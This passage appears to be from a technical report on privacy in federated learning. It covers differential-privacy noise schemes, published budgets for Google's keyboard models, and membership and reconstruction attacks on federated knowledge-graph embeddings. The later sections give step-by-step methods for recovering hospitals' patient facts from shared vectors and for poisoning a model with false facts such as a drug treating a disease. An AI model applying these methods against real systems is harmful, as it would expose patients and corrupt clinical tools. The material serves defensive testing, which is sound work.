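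In a simple version, the server draws fresh noise in every round and also subtracts 90% of the previous round's fresh noise. After 1,000 rounds, only a tenth of each earlier draw is left, and the accumulated noise is 3.3. But the rounds now share noise, which helps an attacker who compares them. To give a phone that takes part once the same guarantee as before, the fresh noise must be 2.3 times as large. This raises the accumulated noise to 7.6, still less than a quarter of the 32 that accumulates with independent noise.

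The advantage disappears for a client that takes part in every round, since its updates may all point in the same direction. For a client that joins all 1,000 of 1,000 rounds, the same calculation gives accumulated noise of 1,000 with independent noise and 1,041 with this correlated scheme. Correlated noise therefore suits phones that take part rarely and at long intervals, but would do little for hospitals that use every patient in every round.

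When a system could use either sampling or correlated noise, the better choice depends partly on the privacy budget. Sampling reduces a small privacy loss per round almost in proportion to q but reduces a large one much less, so sampling tends to do better under very tight privacy limits and correlated noise under looser ones. The gain from correlated noise over independent noise also depends on the learning problem. Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) proved in *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* that this gain varies with, among other things, the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary substantially.

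Google first deployed tree aggregation, which adds noise to partial sums arranged in a binary tree, so the total over 1,000 rounds combines only about ten noisy sums. Later schemes, known as matrix factorisation, use a computer to search for the best pattern of cancellation. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that switching one production model to such a scheme cut ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with everything else unchanged. But the operator has to estimate the number of rounds and the shortest gap between a phone's turns before training starts, and the server has to store hundreds or thousands of noise vectors, each as large as the model. Their own scheme stores only about four such vectors and is less affected by wrong estimates, but adds slightly more noise.

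### The budgets of Google's keyboard models

Xu and colleagues published figures for the models that suggest the next word. The models below all used a noise multiplier of 7 and at least 6,500 phones per round, so the differences in ρ come from the number of rounds and how often each phone took part.

| Model | Estimated phones available | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
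| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.83 million | 530 | 8 | 1.86 |
| English, US | 13 million | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Spanish, Spain | 4.21 million | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 |

A timer on each phone enforces the gap between turns by making the phone wait between two and six days before it can train again. A small population limits how long this gap can be. With a million phones and 6,500 training per round, the gap can be at most 153 rounds.

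Xu and colleagues also compared rounds of 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 against rounds of 6,500 phones with a noise multiplier of 7. The noise relative to the average was the same and the models were about equally accurate, but the larger rounds gave a far stronger privacy guarantee. Starting from a model trained on public web text cut training by about 1,000 rounds on one task. Choosing the clipping bound automatically during training was less reliable, and a German model trained that way made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds.

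At this scale, the noise had little effect on accuracy. Compared with a neural network trained without noise, the first US English model was 0.11% more accurate, but users picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. In five European countries, the private models were 8% to 12% more accurate than the older, non-neural models they replaced.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports privacy budgets between ε = 0.994 and ε = 13.69 for more than 30 models, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The strongest guarantee is for a Brazilian model trained with matrix factorisation. Training used more than 12,000 phones per round, and each phone took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. In Spain, where the population is smaller, changing only the noise scheme lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42.

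They consider ε = 10 reasonable for machine learning and ε = 1 strong. Judging by the limits in the first table, "reasonable" seems generous, but Gaussian noise gives tighter limits. The first Spanish model, from 2022, had ε = 8.9, and the formula gives no useful limit for that value at a 1% FPR. But the model's ρ was 0.81, so μ is about 1.27, and an attacker at that FPR can find at most about 15% of members.

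The guarantees protect each device, so someone with two phones gets less protection. Xu and colleagues add that the guarantees assume phones behave correctly and exclude the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning. Most importantly, the guarantees limit only what the noisy models reveal, not what a Google insider could learn by seeing the updates before the noise was added.

Other companies protect smaller units. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists daily budgets between ε = 2 and ε = 16 for several kinds of statistics that Apple collects from its devices. Apple's documents give budgets per data-collection event, and the blogger converted them to cover everything one person sends in a day. The budget resets each day, so 30 days at ε = 2 add up to ε = 60 if the budgets are simply added.

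### Judging a published guarantee

NIST's advice on differential privacy claims describes a pyramid with ε at the top. The guarantee also depends on the levels below, which cover the unit protected, the correctness of the algorithm and its code, security, the threat model and the way the organisation collects the data. A failure at one level undoes those above it, so a breach that exposes the raw records cancels the guarantee. This description follows the 2023 draft by Near and Darais, which NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025.

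- **Size of ε.** They write that a value of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many deployments use values up to 20, and experiments have shown that the larger ones do not always protect people in practice.
- **Unit.** They call protection for a whole user the safest default, and consider the unit more important in many ways than ε. Protecting single taxi trips, for instance, hides one journey but not where the passenger lives.
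- **Comparisons.** Two values of ε are comparable only if δ and the unit are the same. A guarantee of ρ = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, with exactly the same noise. They recommend converting at δ = 10⁻⁵ and publishing the original parameters as well, so that others can redo the conversion.
- **Code.** They tell developers to use well-tested libraries, because small mistakes in home-made code can break the guarantee.
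- **Other releases.** Differential privacy does not protect statistics that an organisation publishes from the same data without noise.

By the third test, Google's figures are better than they look, because the 2022 Spanish model's ε of 8.9 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ would be below 7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By the last test, the three hospitals would have to either stop publishing exact counts of readmissions from the training data or accept that their noise does not protect those counts.

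### Noise against real attacks on genetic data

Differential privacy with a large budget often stops attacks that its formal guarantee does not rule out. In his study of the 2025 NIST red-team exercise, Bertoli attacked models that four clients had trained to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants. Each client trained one model without noise and two with differential privacy, at ε = 200 and ε = 10 (δ = 10⁻⁵ for both). The attacker was the server, which could query each client's model and knew the training settings. One client colluded by revealing which records it had used.

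Bertoli's attack ran seven standard membership attacks on each record, then trained another model on the colluding client's records to combine the attacks' scores with the record's loss. He compared it with a simplified likelihood-ratio attack, which judged a record's loss against the losses of records known not to be in the training data. The simplification was needed because the attacker had too little data to train shadow models. The test used 116 records for which the attacker knew whether the colluding client had trained on them, and the client had trained on 13 of them.

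| Model | Combined attack, FPR up to 1% | Likelihood-ratio attack, FPR up to 1% | Combined attack, FPR up to 3% | Likelihood-ratio attack, FPR up to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 46% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 200 | 31% | 0% | 38% | 8% |
| ε = 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With only 13 members, the 31% is four people and the 8% is one. A false-positive rate of up to 1% allows one of the 103 non-members to be wrongly identified as a member. An attack that finds a fifth of all members on average would still find none of 13 about once in 20 tries, so the zeros at ε = 10 do not rule out a substantial leak.

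For 73 of the 116 records, the exercise's organisers also scored the attack on whether it could name the client that held the record or say that none did. The combined attack was right 53% of the time without noise, 38% at ε = 200 and 25% at ε = 10. Guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

The noise substantially reduced accuracy in a separate simulation with 50 rounds of federated training. The model reached about 93% accuracy without noise, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, depending on the number of local passes, and 16% to 47% at ε = 10, where guessing among the four colours gives 25%. The records were spread evenly over the clients, and Bertoli expects larger losses when clients' data differ. These results are much worse than Google's because noise reduces accuracy most when there are few records to average it over. The low accuracy at ε = 10 also makes the zeros there less impressive, because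 a model that has learnt almost nothing has little to leak.

### Why weak guarantees can stop known attacks

At ε = 200, e^ε has 87 digits, so the formal guarantee is too weak to matter in practice. The noise still reduced the number of members that the likelihood-ratio attack identified from 12 to zero.

One reason is that the proof assumes a far stronger attacker than Bertoli's, who saw only predictions. The proof's attacker knows every other record, sees every noisy update and targets the most exposed person possible, whose gradient reaches the clipping bound in every round and points away from everyone else's. Most real patients are also less exposed. Once the classifier predicts a patient well, the patient's gradient may have a length of a few hundredths, while the noise is still large enough to hide a gradient of length 1.

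Summarising the guarantee as ε widens the gap. In the example with σ = 1, converting to (ε, δ) raised the limit from 9% to 80%, and cautious accounting inflates ε further.

Another reason is that the known attacks may be weak. The likelihood-ratio attack found no leak in the ε = 200 model at a 1% FPR, while the combined attack found four members. A future attack may find more. If an attack on a model with ε = 200 fails, the hospitals therefore can't conclude that others would fail too. With ε = 1, they would have a limit on leakage that holds against any later attack.

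### What an audit can show

An audit turns the definition around. If an attack achieves a certain TPR and FPR, then whatever the documents claim, the real ε must satisfy

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 for the hospitals' classifier, and an auditor identifies 10% of the members at an FPR of 1%. Then ε is at least ln(10) ≈ 2.3, and the claim is false. The usual cause is a coding mistake, such as clipping a batch's average gradient instead of each patient's gradient. Audits are most useful for catching such mistakes, because a privacy proof doesn't apply to code that departs from the algorithm it covers.

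An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so it cannot show that ε is small. The number of people tested limits how high that bound can be. With 103 non-members, the smallest observable non-zero FPR is 1/103, so even an attack that finds every member and wrongly flags one non-member gives only ε ≥ 4.6. By this measure, Bertoli's undefended model has an ε of at least 4.5, although its true value is infinite. The combined attack on the ε = 200 model gives a lower bound of 3.5, which falls to about 0.9 after allowing for chance in such a small sample. Hospital 3 could raise the 4.6 limit to about 8 by leaving 3,000 patients out of a simulated run.

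Xu and Zhang mention audit research suggesting that private models may protect people better than their worst-case guarantees imply. That is plausible, but each audit measures protection only against the attacker it simulates. The hospitals' auditor should therefore receive the noisy sum from every round, as a partner hospital does, and should plant invented patients whose gradients reach the clipping bound. A test that only queries the finished classifier would miss most of the information a partner could use.

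## Testing a federated knowledge graph for leaked facts

The hospitals' shared knowledge graph leaks information more directly than their classifier. The classifier's weights blend the influence of thousands of patients, but FedE keeps a separate row of numbers for each patient, drug and disease. An attacker who wants to know whether Hospital 2's graph contains (patient 17, diagnosed with, asthma) can look directly at the rows for patient 17 and asthma. The basic published attacks need little more than subtraction, so the hospitals can easily run them on their own system.

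### What FedE reveals before any attack

When the server in Chen and colleagues' design merges the hospitals' entity lists into one table, it builds an *existence vector* for each client, a column of ones and zeros that marks which rows the client has. The server uses these vectors to divide each row's total by the number of clients that have that row. If the entries for patient 17 are 1, 1 and 0, the coordinator knows that this patient has attended Hospitals 1 and 2 but not Hospital 3.

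No attack on the classifier gives such a certain answer. If Hospital 3 were a psychiatric clinic, its list alone would disclose who its patients are, without any triples. A rare disorder on one hospital's list is as revealing as the disorder's non-zero row was in the classifier's gradient. Chen and colleagues' privacy claim concerns only what one client can learn about another, so it does not cover these leaks to the server, which they allow to read every list.

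The other hospitals also learn which patients they share. A row that only Hospital 1 has comes back exactly as Hospital 1 uploaded it, so if a row comes back changed, another hospital has it too. Hu and colleagues use this comparison as the first step of an attack, but for hospitals the comparison is itself a leak, because after one round Hospital 1 knows which of its patients have also attended Hospital 2 or 3. If Hospitals 1 and 2 pool their uploads, they can tell which of their patients have also attended Hospital 3.

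Any design that publishes a vector for each entity reveals which entities are in the graph. For this reason, Hu and colleagues decided against using differential privacy to hide whether an entity is present. Their own defence protects triples but leaves the entity lists exposed.

### Reconstruction by the coordinator and one hospital

Zhang and colleagues measured how many triples a server could recover with one client's help. They call the server malicious, but it does not have to alter anything. It only needs a traitor, say Hospital 1, to hand over its entities and relations with their vectors. To attack Hospital 2 under TransE, the coordinator then does the following:

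1. It compares each entity vector from Hospital 2 with Hospital 1's entity vectors and gives it the name of the most similar one.
2. For a pair of Hospital 2's entities, it subtracts the head from the tail. The result is the vector that a relation between the two would have.
3. It compares this vector with Hospital 1's relation vectors and picks the relation with the highest cosine similarity.
4. It combines the three names into a triple.

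Suppose Hospital 2's vectors are (0.4, 0.3) for patient 17 and (0.9, 0.7) for asthma. Subtracting the patient's vector from asthma's gives (0.5, 0.4). Hospital 1's vectors are (0.5, 0.3) for "diagnosed with" and (−0.1, 0.6) for "has a family history of". The difference has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first and only 0.49 with the second, so the coordinator concludes that Hospital 2 has diagnosed patient 17 with asthma.

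Hospital 1's relation vectors work on Hospital 2's entities, even though FedE never shares relation vectors, because both hospitals train against the same table of entities. A vector that leads from patients to their diseases therefore has to point in much the same direction at both hospitals.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on FB15k-237 with three clients. They gave the server a share of the traitor's names and vectors and counted what it recovered from another client:

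| Share of the traitor's vectors that the server had | Entities identified | Triples recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 6% |
| 50% | 48% | 20% |
| 100% | 97% | 74% |

The results for the third client were almost identical.

The share of triples rises faster than the share of entities because the server must name both entities in a triple. With 29% of entities named, it can name both ends of about 0.29 × 0.29 = 8% of triples, and it recovered 6%. By this rough calculation, in all three tests the server recovered between 72% and 83% of the triples it could have recovered. The lower recovery in the table's lower rows is therefore mostly due to missing names. In FedE itself the server has the names, because the hospitals send their entity lists before training. The coordinator needs only Hospital 1's relation vectors, perhaps a few dozen of them, so the 74% figure applies even if Hospital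 1 hands over very little.

These results depend on splitting the triples among clients at random. Even with five clients, every client still had all 237 relations, so the traitor could name every relation in the victim's graph. Chen and colleagues split the triples by relation, giving each of three clients an average of 79 relations that no other client had. Under that split, a traitor would have no vector for any of the victim's relations, and the matching in step 3 would produce only wrong names. The hospitals are closer to the random split, but a federation of a hospital, a pharmacy chain and an insurer would be closer to the split by relation.

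A bigger gap in the evidence is that Zhang and colleagues report the share of true triples the server recovered, but not how many false ones it produced. As they describe it, the procedure assigns the most similar relation to every pair of entities and never marks a pair as unrelated. Each client in their test had about 100,000 triples and about 14,000 entities, which make nearly 200 million ordered pairs. The 74% therefore means that the attack usually identifies the relation correctly when two entities are linked, which is still impressive with 237 relations to choose from. It does not mean that the coordinator could produce a mostly correct copy of Hospital 2's graph.

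Cosine similarity makes the problem worse because it ignores vector length. If two entities' embeddings differ by (0.05, 0.03), the difference matches "diagnosed with" perfectly, although TransE would give the triple a poor score. A tester who reproduces this attack should use the model's own score and set a minimum score for accepting a triple.

### How the coordinator finds links on its own

Hu and colleagues' server attack does try to separate linked pairs from unlinked ones, and it needs no traitor. The coordinator follows the protocol throughout. It takes one hospital's entity vectors and subtracts every vector from every other. Under TransE, pairs that the same relation links should all have nearly the same difference, and unrelated pairs should not. For example:

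| Head | Tail | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 17 (0.2, 0.1) | Type 2 diabetes (0.7, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Patient 18 (0.9, 0.2) | Psoriasis (1.4, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Patient 17 (0.2, 0.1) | Psoriasis (1.4, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| Patient 18 (0.9, 0.2) | Type 2 diabetes (0.7, 0.4) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The repeated difference suggests that patient 17 has diabetes and patient 18 has psoriasis, but two matches are weak evidence. The four points form a parallelogram, so the difference between the two patients, (0.7, 0.1), also equals the difference between the two diseases. The true relation stands out only when many pairs share it. If 100 patients each had a different disease, (0.5, 0.3) would occur 100 times and each accidental match only twice.

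A hospital with 4,000 entities has about 16 million such differences. The coordinator sorts them into twice as many clusters as there are relations and keeps the clusters whose members lie closest together. If the difference for a candidate pair falls into one of these, the coordinator concludes that some relation links the two entities.

To name the relation, it uses an *auxiliary* graph from the same field, which may be public or may just encode common sense, such as that a patient is usually linked to a disease by a diagnosis. This works less well when two kinds of entity can be linked in several ways. For example, a patient may be taking a drug or be allergic to it, and an auxiliary graph that only lists possible links can't show which is true. Hu and colleagues note that if a client colludes with the server, the client's own relation information replaces the auxiliary graph.

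Clustering does not work for DistMult and ComplEx, which multiply vectors instead of adding them. Take a DistMult relation with the vector (1, 1). The pair (1, 2) and (3, 1) scores 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the pair (2, 0.5) and (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. The two triples are equally plausible under the model, but the differences between the vectors in each pair, (2, −1) and (0, 1.5), are far apart. Dividing or multiplying the vectors instead of subtracting them would not help, since very different pairs can have the same score.

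Choosing DistMult for this reason would be a mistake, because if one hospital colludes, the coordinator doesn't have to work out a relation vector from the entities. It can put the colluder's vector for "diagnosed with" into the score function with Hospital 2's vectors for a patient and a disease, and check whether the score is high. This works in principle for any score function, and a curious client can do much the same without the coordinator.

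### How one hospital can test another's triples

In Hu and colleagues' passive client attack, the attacker follows the protocol and uses only what it receives. Suppose only Hospitals 1 and 2 take part, and Hospital 1 wants to know whether Hospital 2 has diagnosed patient 17 with asthma.

First, Hospital 1 removes its own share from the shared rows. If N clients contributed to a row, the average of the others' vectors is

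(N × global − own) / (N − 1)

For patient 17, this gives (0.4, 0.3), as in the earlier subtraction example. For asthma, it uploaded (0.1, 0.9) and received (0.5, 0.8), so Hospital 2's vector is (0.9, 0.7). With two clients, this method recovers the vector exactly.

Hospital 1 does not know Hospital 2's vector for "diagnosed with", so it uses its own, (0.5, 0.3). Hu and colleagues expect this substitute to improve during training, as the shared rows carry more of the victim's information. With Hospital 2's entity vectors, (0.4, 0.3) + (0.5, 0.3) = (0.9, 0.6), which is 0.1 away from asthma. With Hospital 1's entity vectors, the distance is 0.78, as in the first section. The triple fits Hospital 2's vectors far better than Hospital 1's, so Hospital 2 probably has it.

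Dividing one score by the other is sensible because it partly corrects for triples that would score as plausible under any model. But anyone who implements the attack should check whether a high or a low ratio indicates a leak. Under the published formula, a triple is judged leaked when the ratio is high, whereas according to the accompanying explanation, a lower score makes the triple more likely to exist. With TransE, the ratio in the example is 0.1 / 0.78 = 0.13, so here a low ratio indicates a leak.

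The result is less clear with more hospitals. Hu and colleagues set N to the number of clients that the federation announces, but FedE averages only over those that have the entity. If the federation has three hospitals and only Hospitals 1 and 2 have patient 17, using N = 3 gives (0.35, 0.25) instead of (0.4, 0.3). If all three have the patient, the formula gives the average of Hospital 2's and Hospital 3's vectors, so Hospital 1 cannot tell whose triple it has found. A client can attack only entities that it also has, unless the server colludes and supplies the victim's complete table.

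### Damaging a row to see who repairs it

Besides subtracting, a malicious hospital can reverse the tail's vector in its own upload and observe the result, as in Hu and colleagues' active attack. To test for (patient 17, diagnosed with, type 2 diabetes), Hospital 1 uploads (−0.7, −0.4) for diabetes instead of (0.7, 0.4). If Hospital 2 uploads (0.7, 0.4), the shared row becomes (0, 0), and the triple misses its target by 0.81.

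If Hospital 2 has the triple, its training pulls the vectors back together over the next few rounds, and the distance might shrink to 0.2. Otherwise, it might still be 0.7. Hospital 1 divides the distance after the damage by the distance a few rounds later, which gives about 4 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. If the ratio is above a threshold, it concludes that Hospital 2 has the triple. Nasr and colleagues' loss-raising attack on classifiers works on the same principle.

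In a hospital, this version would probably raise many false alarms. If Hospital 2 has 400 other patients with diabetes, their triples will repair the diabetes row and restore the score for patient 17, whether or not patient 17 is also one of its diabetes patients. An attacker could avoid this by damaging the patient's row instead, because few triples mention any one patient. The hospitals should test that variant too, since it is just as easy.

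### How well the three attacks worked

Hu and colleagues trained federated models on FB15k-237 and on NELL-995, a graph of facts that a program collected from the web. They ran each attack every five rounds and reported its best *F1 score*. This score combines precision with recall, the share of members that the attack finds (its true-positive rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

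| Attacker | Data | TransE | RotatE | DistMult | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server, by clustering | FB15k-237 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Does not work | Does not work |
| Server, by clustering | NELL-995 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Does not work | Does not work |
| Curious client | FB15k-237 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Curious client | NELL-995 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Malicious client | FB15k-237 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
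| Malicious client | NELL-995 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The malicious client usually did better than the curious one with TransE and RotatE, and usually worse with DistMult and ComplEx. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the fact that reversing a tail vector has little effect on the scores of the two multiplying models. Another possible cause is that a ratio of scores is hard to interpret when the scores can change sign, as in DistMult, where reversing the tail turns a score of 5 into −5.

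The server's clustering attack and the curious client's comparison attack improved during early training, then levelled off as the model settled. The malicious client's attack worked best in the first rounds and got worse later because it relies on how much the vectors change between rounds. A hospital that tests only the final vectors would therefore underestimate the malicious client's attack, and one that tests only the first rounds would underestimate the other two.

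### What the F1 scores hide

The test behind these scores favoured the attacker, because 500 of its 1,000 triples were in the victim's training data. An attacker who labels every triple a member, without looking at any vector, finds all 500 members with 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.667. The useful range of the table therefore starts at 0.667, and the curious client's 0.72 with TransE on FB15k-237 is only slightly better than this baseline.

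An F1 score also does not show how many non-member triples the attacker wrongly labels as members. An F1 of 0.724 could mean that the attacker found 57% of the members with no false positives, which would be a serious breach, or that it found 95% of the members but also flagged two thirds of the non-members, which would be nearly useless. Hu and colleagues also plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for TransE and RotatE, but with 500 non-members, the smallest non-zero false-positive rate they could measure is 0.2%.

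In a real attack, members would also make up a much smaller share of the candidate triples than they did in the test. Suppose the server's score of 0.878 with TransE on FB15k-237 means that precision and recall were both 87.8%. The attack then wrongly flags about 12% of non-members. If 3% of the candidates are members, its precision drops to 18%. If the attacker tries every pair of entities in a graph like Zhang and colleagues', where about one pair in 1,900 is linked, precision drops to about 0.4%.

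The 3% comes from a realistic example in *Link Inference Attack on Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Graphs* (Bouguerra, Harrouche and colleagues, 2026), in which an owner publishes a graph after deleting one sensitive relation. The attacker has the rest of the graph and some known examples of the deleted relation, but no uploads or trained model from the owner. For the relation between films and genres in FB15k-237, about 3% of the 283,831 candidate pairs were true. The paper measures the attack by *average precision*, which is high only if the attacker's most confident guesses are nearly all correct. Random guessing scores the share of true pairs, here about 0.03.

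Their simpler attack, a logistic regression, had an AUC of 0.958 but an average precision of only 0.438. AUC, the standard measure on balanced tests, makes the attack look nearly perfect, although many of its positive predictions would be wrong. Their stronger attack, which used decision trees, reached an average precision of 0.949, so an attack can still be harmful when the candidate list is realistic. However, that attacker learned from an unusually complete set of correct answers. When Bouguerra and colleagues gave the attacker a more limited set of known facts, the average precision for the same relation was 0.29.

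Another weakness of the test by Hu and colleagues is that they say they randomly generated the 1,000 triples but don't specify whether these were real facts from the benchmark or arbitrary combinations. If the non-members are nonsense, such as a toddler diagnosed with prostate cancer, an attack can score well by recognising implausible triples, so a high score would not show that the vectors leak anything. If they are true facts that the victim's graph happens to lack, the attack has to detect whether a triple was used in training.

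On the other hand, better attacks probably exist. The clustering attack uses the vectors from only one round, although the coordinator receives a new set every round. As the section on reconstruction explained, a TransE training step moves the head and tail of a triple in opposite directions. A server could track these movements over hundreds of rounds and combine them with the clusters. The F1 table may therefore overstate how well these three attacks would work in a hospital and still understate what a determined coordinator could do.

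### Using leaked facts to plant false ones

An attacker can also use a leak to prepare sabotage. *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) describes how to make a victim's model predict specific false facts, for example that a drug treats a disease it does not treat. If Hospital 2's graph were stored centrally, the attacker could insert the false triple there. In a federated system the triples stay at Hospital 2, so the attacker has to work through the shared vectors in three stages:

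1. The attacker infers which of the targeted relations are in the victim's graph.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model of the victim on false triples that use those relations.
3. The attacker uploads vectors based on the shadow model, adjusting them as training continues, so that averaging gradually moves the victim's vectors towards the false facts.

With TransE on WN18RR, a graph of English words and their relations, the sabotage had a 100% success rate, and the victim's model did its original task almost as well as before. That rate doesn't measure how often the first stage inferred relations correctly, but the sabotage would probably have failed often if the inferred relations had usually been wrong.

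A leak of relations could therefore harm the hospitals' patients as well as expose them. A clinician who uses link prediction to check a prescription might see the planted fact, and the hospitals would not notice it from the model's MRR, which hardly changes.

### Has anyone confirmed these attacks since?

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the attacks by Zhang and colleagues or Hu and colleagues in 2025 or 2026, or a clearly stronger triple inference attack on federated entity vectors. Recent papers still rely on the originals. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the literature up to 29 September 2026, lists entity sets and triples as the main things that shared knowledge leaks, and cites the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that triples can be rebuilt. Bouguerra and colleagues likewise cite Hu and colleagues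 as the example of inference in the federated setting. The numbers in this section therefore come from two research groups, both using public benchmarks, and nobody has measured these attacks on real patient graphs.

Researchers have done more work on federated *graph neural networks*, which compute each node's representation from its neighbours. Clients share the network's weights rather than a vector for every entity, so the attacks above do not carry over directly, but one recent attack uses the same idea as the reversed tail vector. In *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a malicious client disturbs one node and watches which others change. The client can flip the node's label, which requires only control of its own data and the ability to query the model, or alter its local training to raise the loss on that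 node. The network's computation spreads the disturbance to linked nodes, while unlinked nodes hardly change.

In their example, a compromised hospital wants to know whether a patient also attends other hospitals or is related to another patient. The hospital controls its own records, so it may register invented patients to help the attack. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, the version that raises the loss had 91% precision and 92% recall. Precision depends on the share of linked pairs among the candidates here too, so the hospitals should not expect 91% on a full list of patient pairs. The result does support the general idea that damaging one item and watching its neighbours can reveal links.

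Other attacks on these networks recover less information. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) tests whether a node was in the training data and which client held it. On citation graphs, with one common type of network, its membership attack typically had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.65, while earlier attacks reached at most 0.60. These results are modestly better than guessing and suggest that shared network weights reveal less about individual entities than a shared table with a row for each entity, although the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

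A third line of work looks at vectors that a client shares only once. *Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (2026) studies vectors computed from a graph's pattern of connections. An eavesdropper only has to read these vectors, because they carry the graph's structure. FedE's entity rows also carry structure, so they would leak even if every hospital and the coordinator followed the protocol.

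### A test for the hospitals' graph

Hospital 3 can simulate the whole federation on its own computers, as it did for the classifier, but it should change the test to fit a graph.

1. Divide the 6,000 patients among three simulated hospitals, put some patients in two of them, and give all three the same relations. Before training, remove a random tenth of the true diagnoses and prescriptions from all three graphs. These removed facts are the most informative non-members, because they are as plausible as the facts that remain.
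2. Build a realistic list of candidates. For example, test each patient against 200 common diagnoses. If a patient has four of them on average, 2% of the candidates are true.
3. Measure what an attacker could guess without any uploads. Hospital 1 can train a model on its own graph alone and rank the candidates by score. A patient who takes metformin probably has diabetes, and nobody needs a leak to infer that. Bouguerra and colleagues' attacker, who had no uploads, ranked the right genre first for 74% of the films whose genre was hidden. The definition of leakage in *Federated Agent Optimization* allows for this, as it counts only the advantage that the uploads give the strongest attack over an attack without them.
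4. Run the attacks from every role: the coordinator alone, Hospital 1 alone, Hospital 1 with damaged rows, and the coordinator together with Hospital 1. In the last case, the coordinator should put Hospital 1's relation vectors into the score function instead of comparing cosines. Attack in the first few rounds as well as the late ones.
5. Choose the thresholds and the best round on one simulated run, and measure the results on another. Hu and colleagues reported the best round of each attack, which a real attacker could not identify with certainty.
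6. Report average precision, the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the same figures for the attacker without uploads.

The hospitals should also report results separately for patients with many recorded facts and patients with few, because an average over all patients would hide any difference in risk between them. In the classifier, unusual patients were the most exposed. In a graph, Bouguerra and colleagues found that highly connected entities were more exposed. Their attack failed for a relation with only 122 triples, though they had only three entities to test it on. A patient with thirty admissions may therefore be at greater risk in the knowledge graph than a patient with one rare disease.

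The simulation can also show how many triples the coordinator recovers for patients who attend only one hospital. Averaging does not mix these patients' rows with rows from other hospitals, and secure aggregation would not protect them either, because the sum over one hospital is that hospital's own vector.

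## Protecting the shared embeddings of a federated knowledge graph

All the attacks on FedE start from the entity vectors that the hospitals upload. The hospitals can avoid these attacks by sharing something else. If they have to share entity vectors, they can mask the vectors or add noise to them.

### Sharing relations instead of entities

Zhang and colleagues proposed a replacement for FedE, called FedR, in the paper in which they reconstructed triples from it. Under FedR, each hospital keeps its entity vectors at home and sends its relation vectors:

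1. Before training, the hospitals run a *private set union*, a cryptographic protocol that gives the coordinator the combined list of relations without showing which hospital has which. The coordinator assigns each relation a random vector and sends the table to everyone.
2. Each hospital trains on its own triples for a few passes, adjusting its entity vectors and the relation vectors.
3. It uploads its relation table and a list of ones and zeros marking the relations it has, both masked with secure aggregation. Without the masks, a row of zeros would tell the coordinator that a hospital lacks that relation.
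4. The coordinator adds up the tables and the lists, divides each row by its count and returns the averages.

Under TransE, anyone who knows two entity vectors can work out which relation would join them, but a relation vector alone fits infinitely many entity pairs. For example, the relation vector (0.5, 0.3) takes (0.2, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.4), and also (5, 5) to (5.5, 5.3). Adding the same vector to every entity leaves every score unchanged, so two hospitals with identical relation vectors can have quite different entity vectors.

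Zhang and colleagues repeated their reconstruction attack on FB15k-237 without the masks. They also gave the server every client's entity vectors, without names, though FedR never uploads these vectors. With one client colluding, the server identified 1.45% of another client's entities and recovered 0.35% of its triples under FedR, compared with 97% and 74% under FedE.

The attack was weak, however, because it identified entities by comparing vectors across clients, and those vectors are no longer aligned. A better attack would subtract entity vectors from each other and look for the shared relation vectors among the differences, which stay the same when the whole table shifts. That could recover the structure of Hospital 2's graph, though not the entity names. The 0.35% figure is therefore reassuring only as long as the entity vectors stay on the clients.

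### The claim of no leakage

Zhang and colleagues report that the server recovered nothing when the set union and masks were on, and conclude that FedR has "NO privacy leakage". Their result covers only one attack by the server. They did not test an attack by a curious hospital, which receives the averaged relation table in every round.

Hospital 1 can learn about the other hospitals from the relation names in the table. If the table lists "enrolled in HIV drug trial" and Hospital 1 has no such relation, then Hospital 2 or 3 runs the trial. Replacing the names with codes would help only partly, because TransE gives relations with similar meanings similar vectors. Bouguerra and colleagues used this similarity to find films whose genre a graph's owner had hidden. They started with the 70% of films whose genre was visible and ended up identifying 99.8% of all films that had a genre, visible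 or hidden.

If only one other hospital has a relation, Hospital 1 can also recover that hospital's vector exactly by subtracting its own share from the average. For a common relation such as "diagnosed with", the vector condenses thousands of facts into 128 numbers and probably shows little about any one patient. If a relation has only two or three triples, its vector reflects those few facts. The hospitals should leave such relations out of the shared table and test the rest with the client attacks from the previous section.

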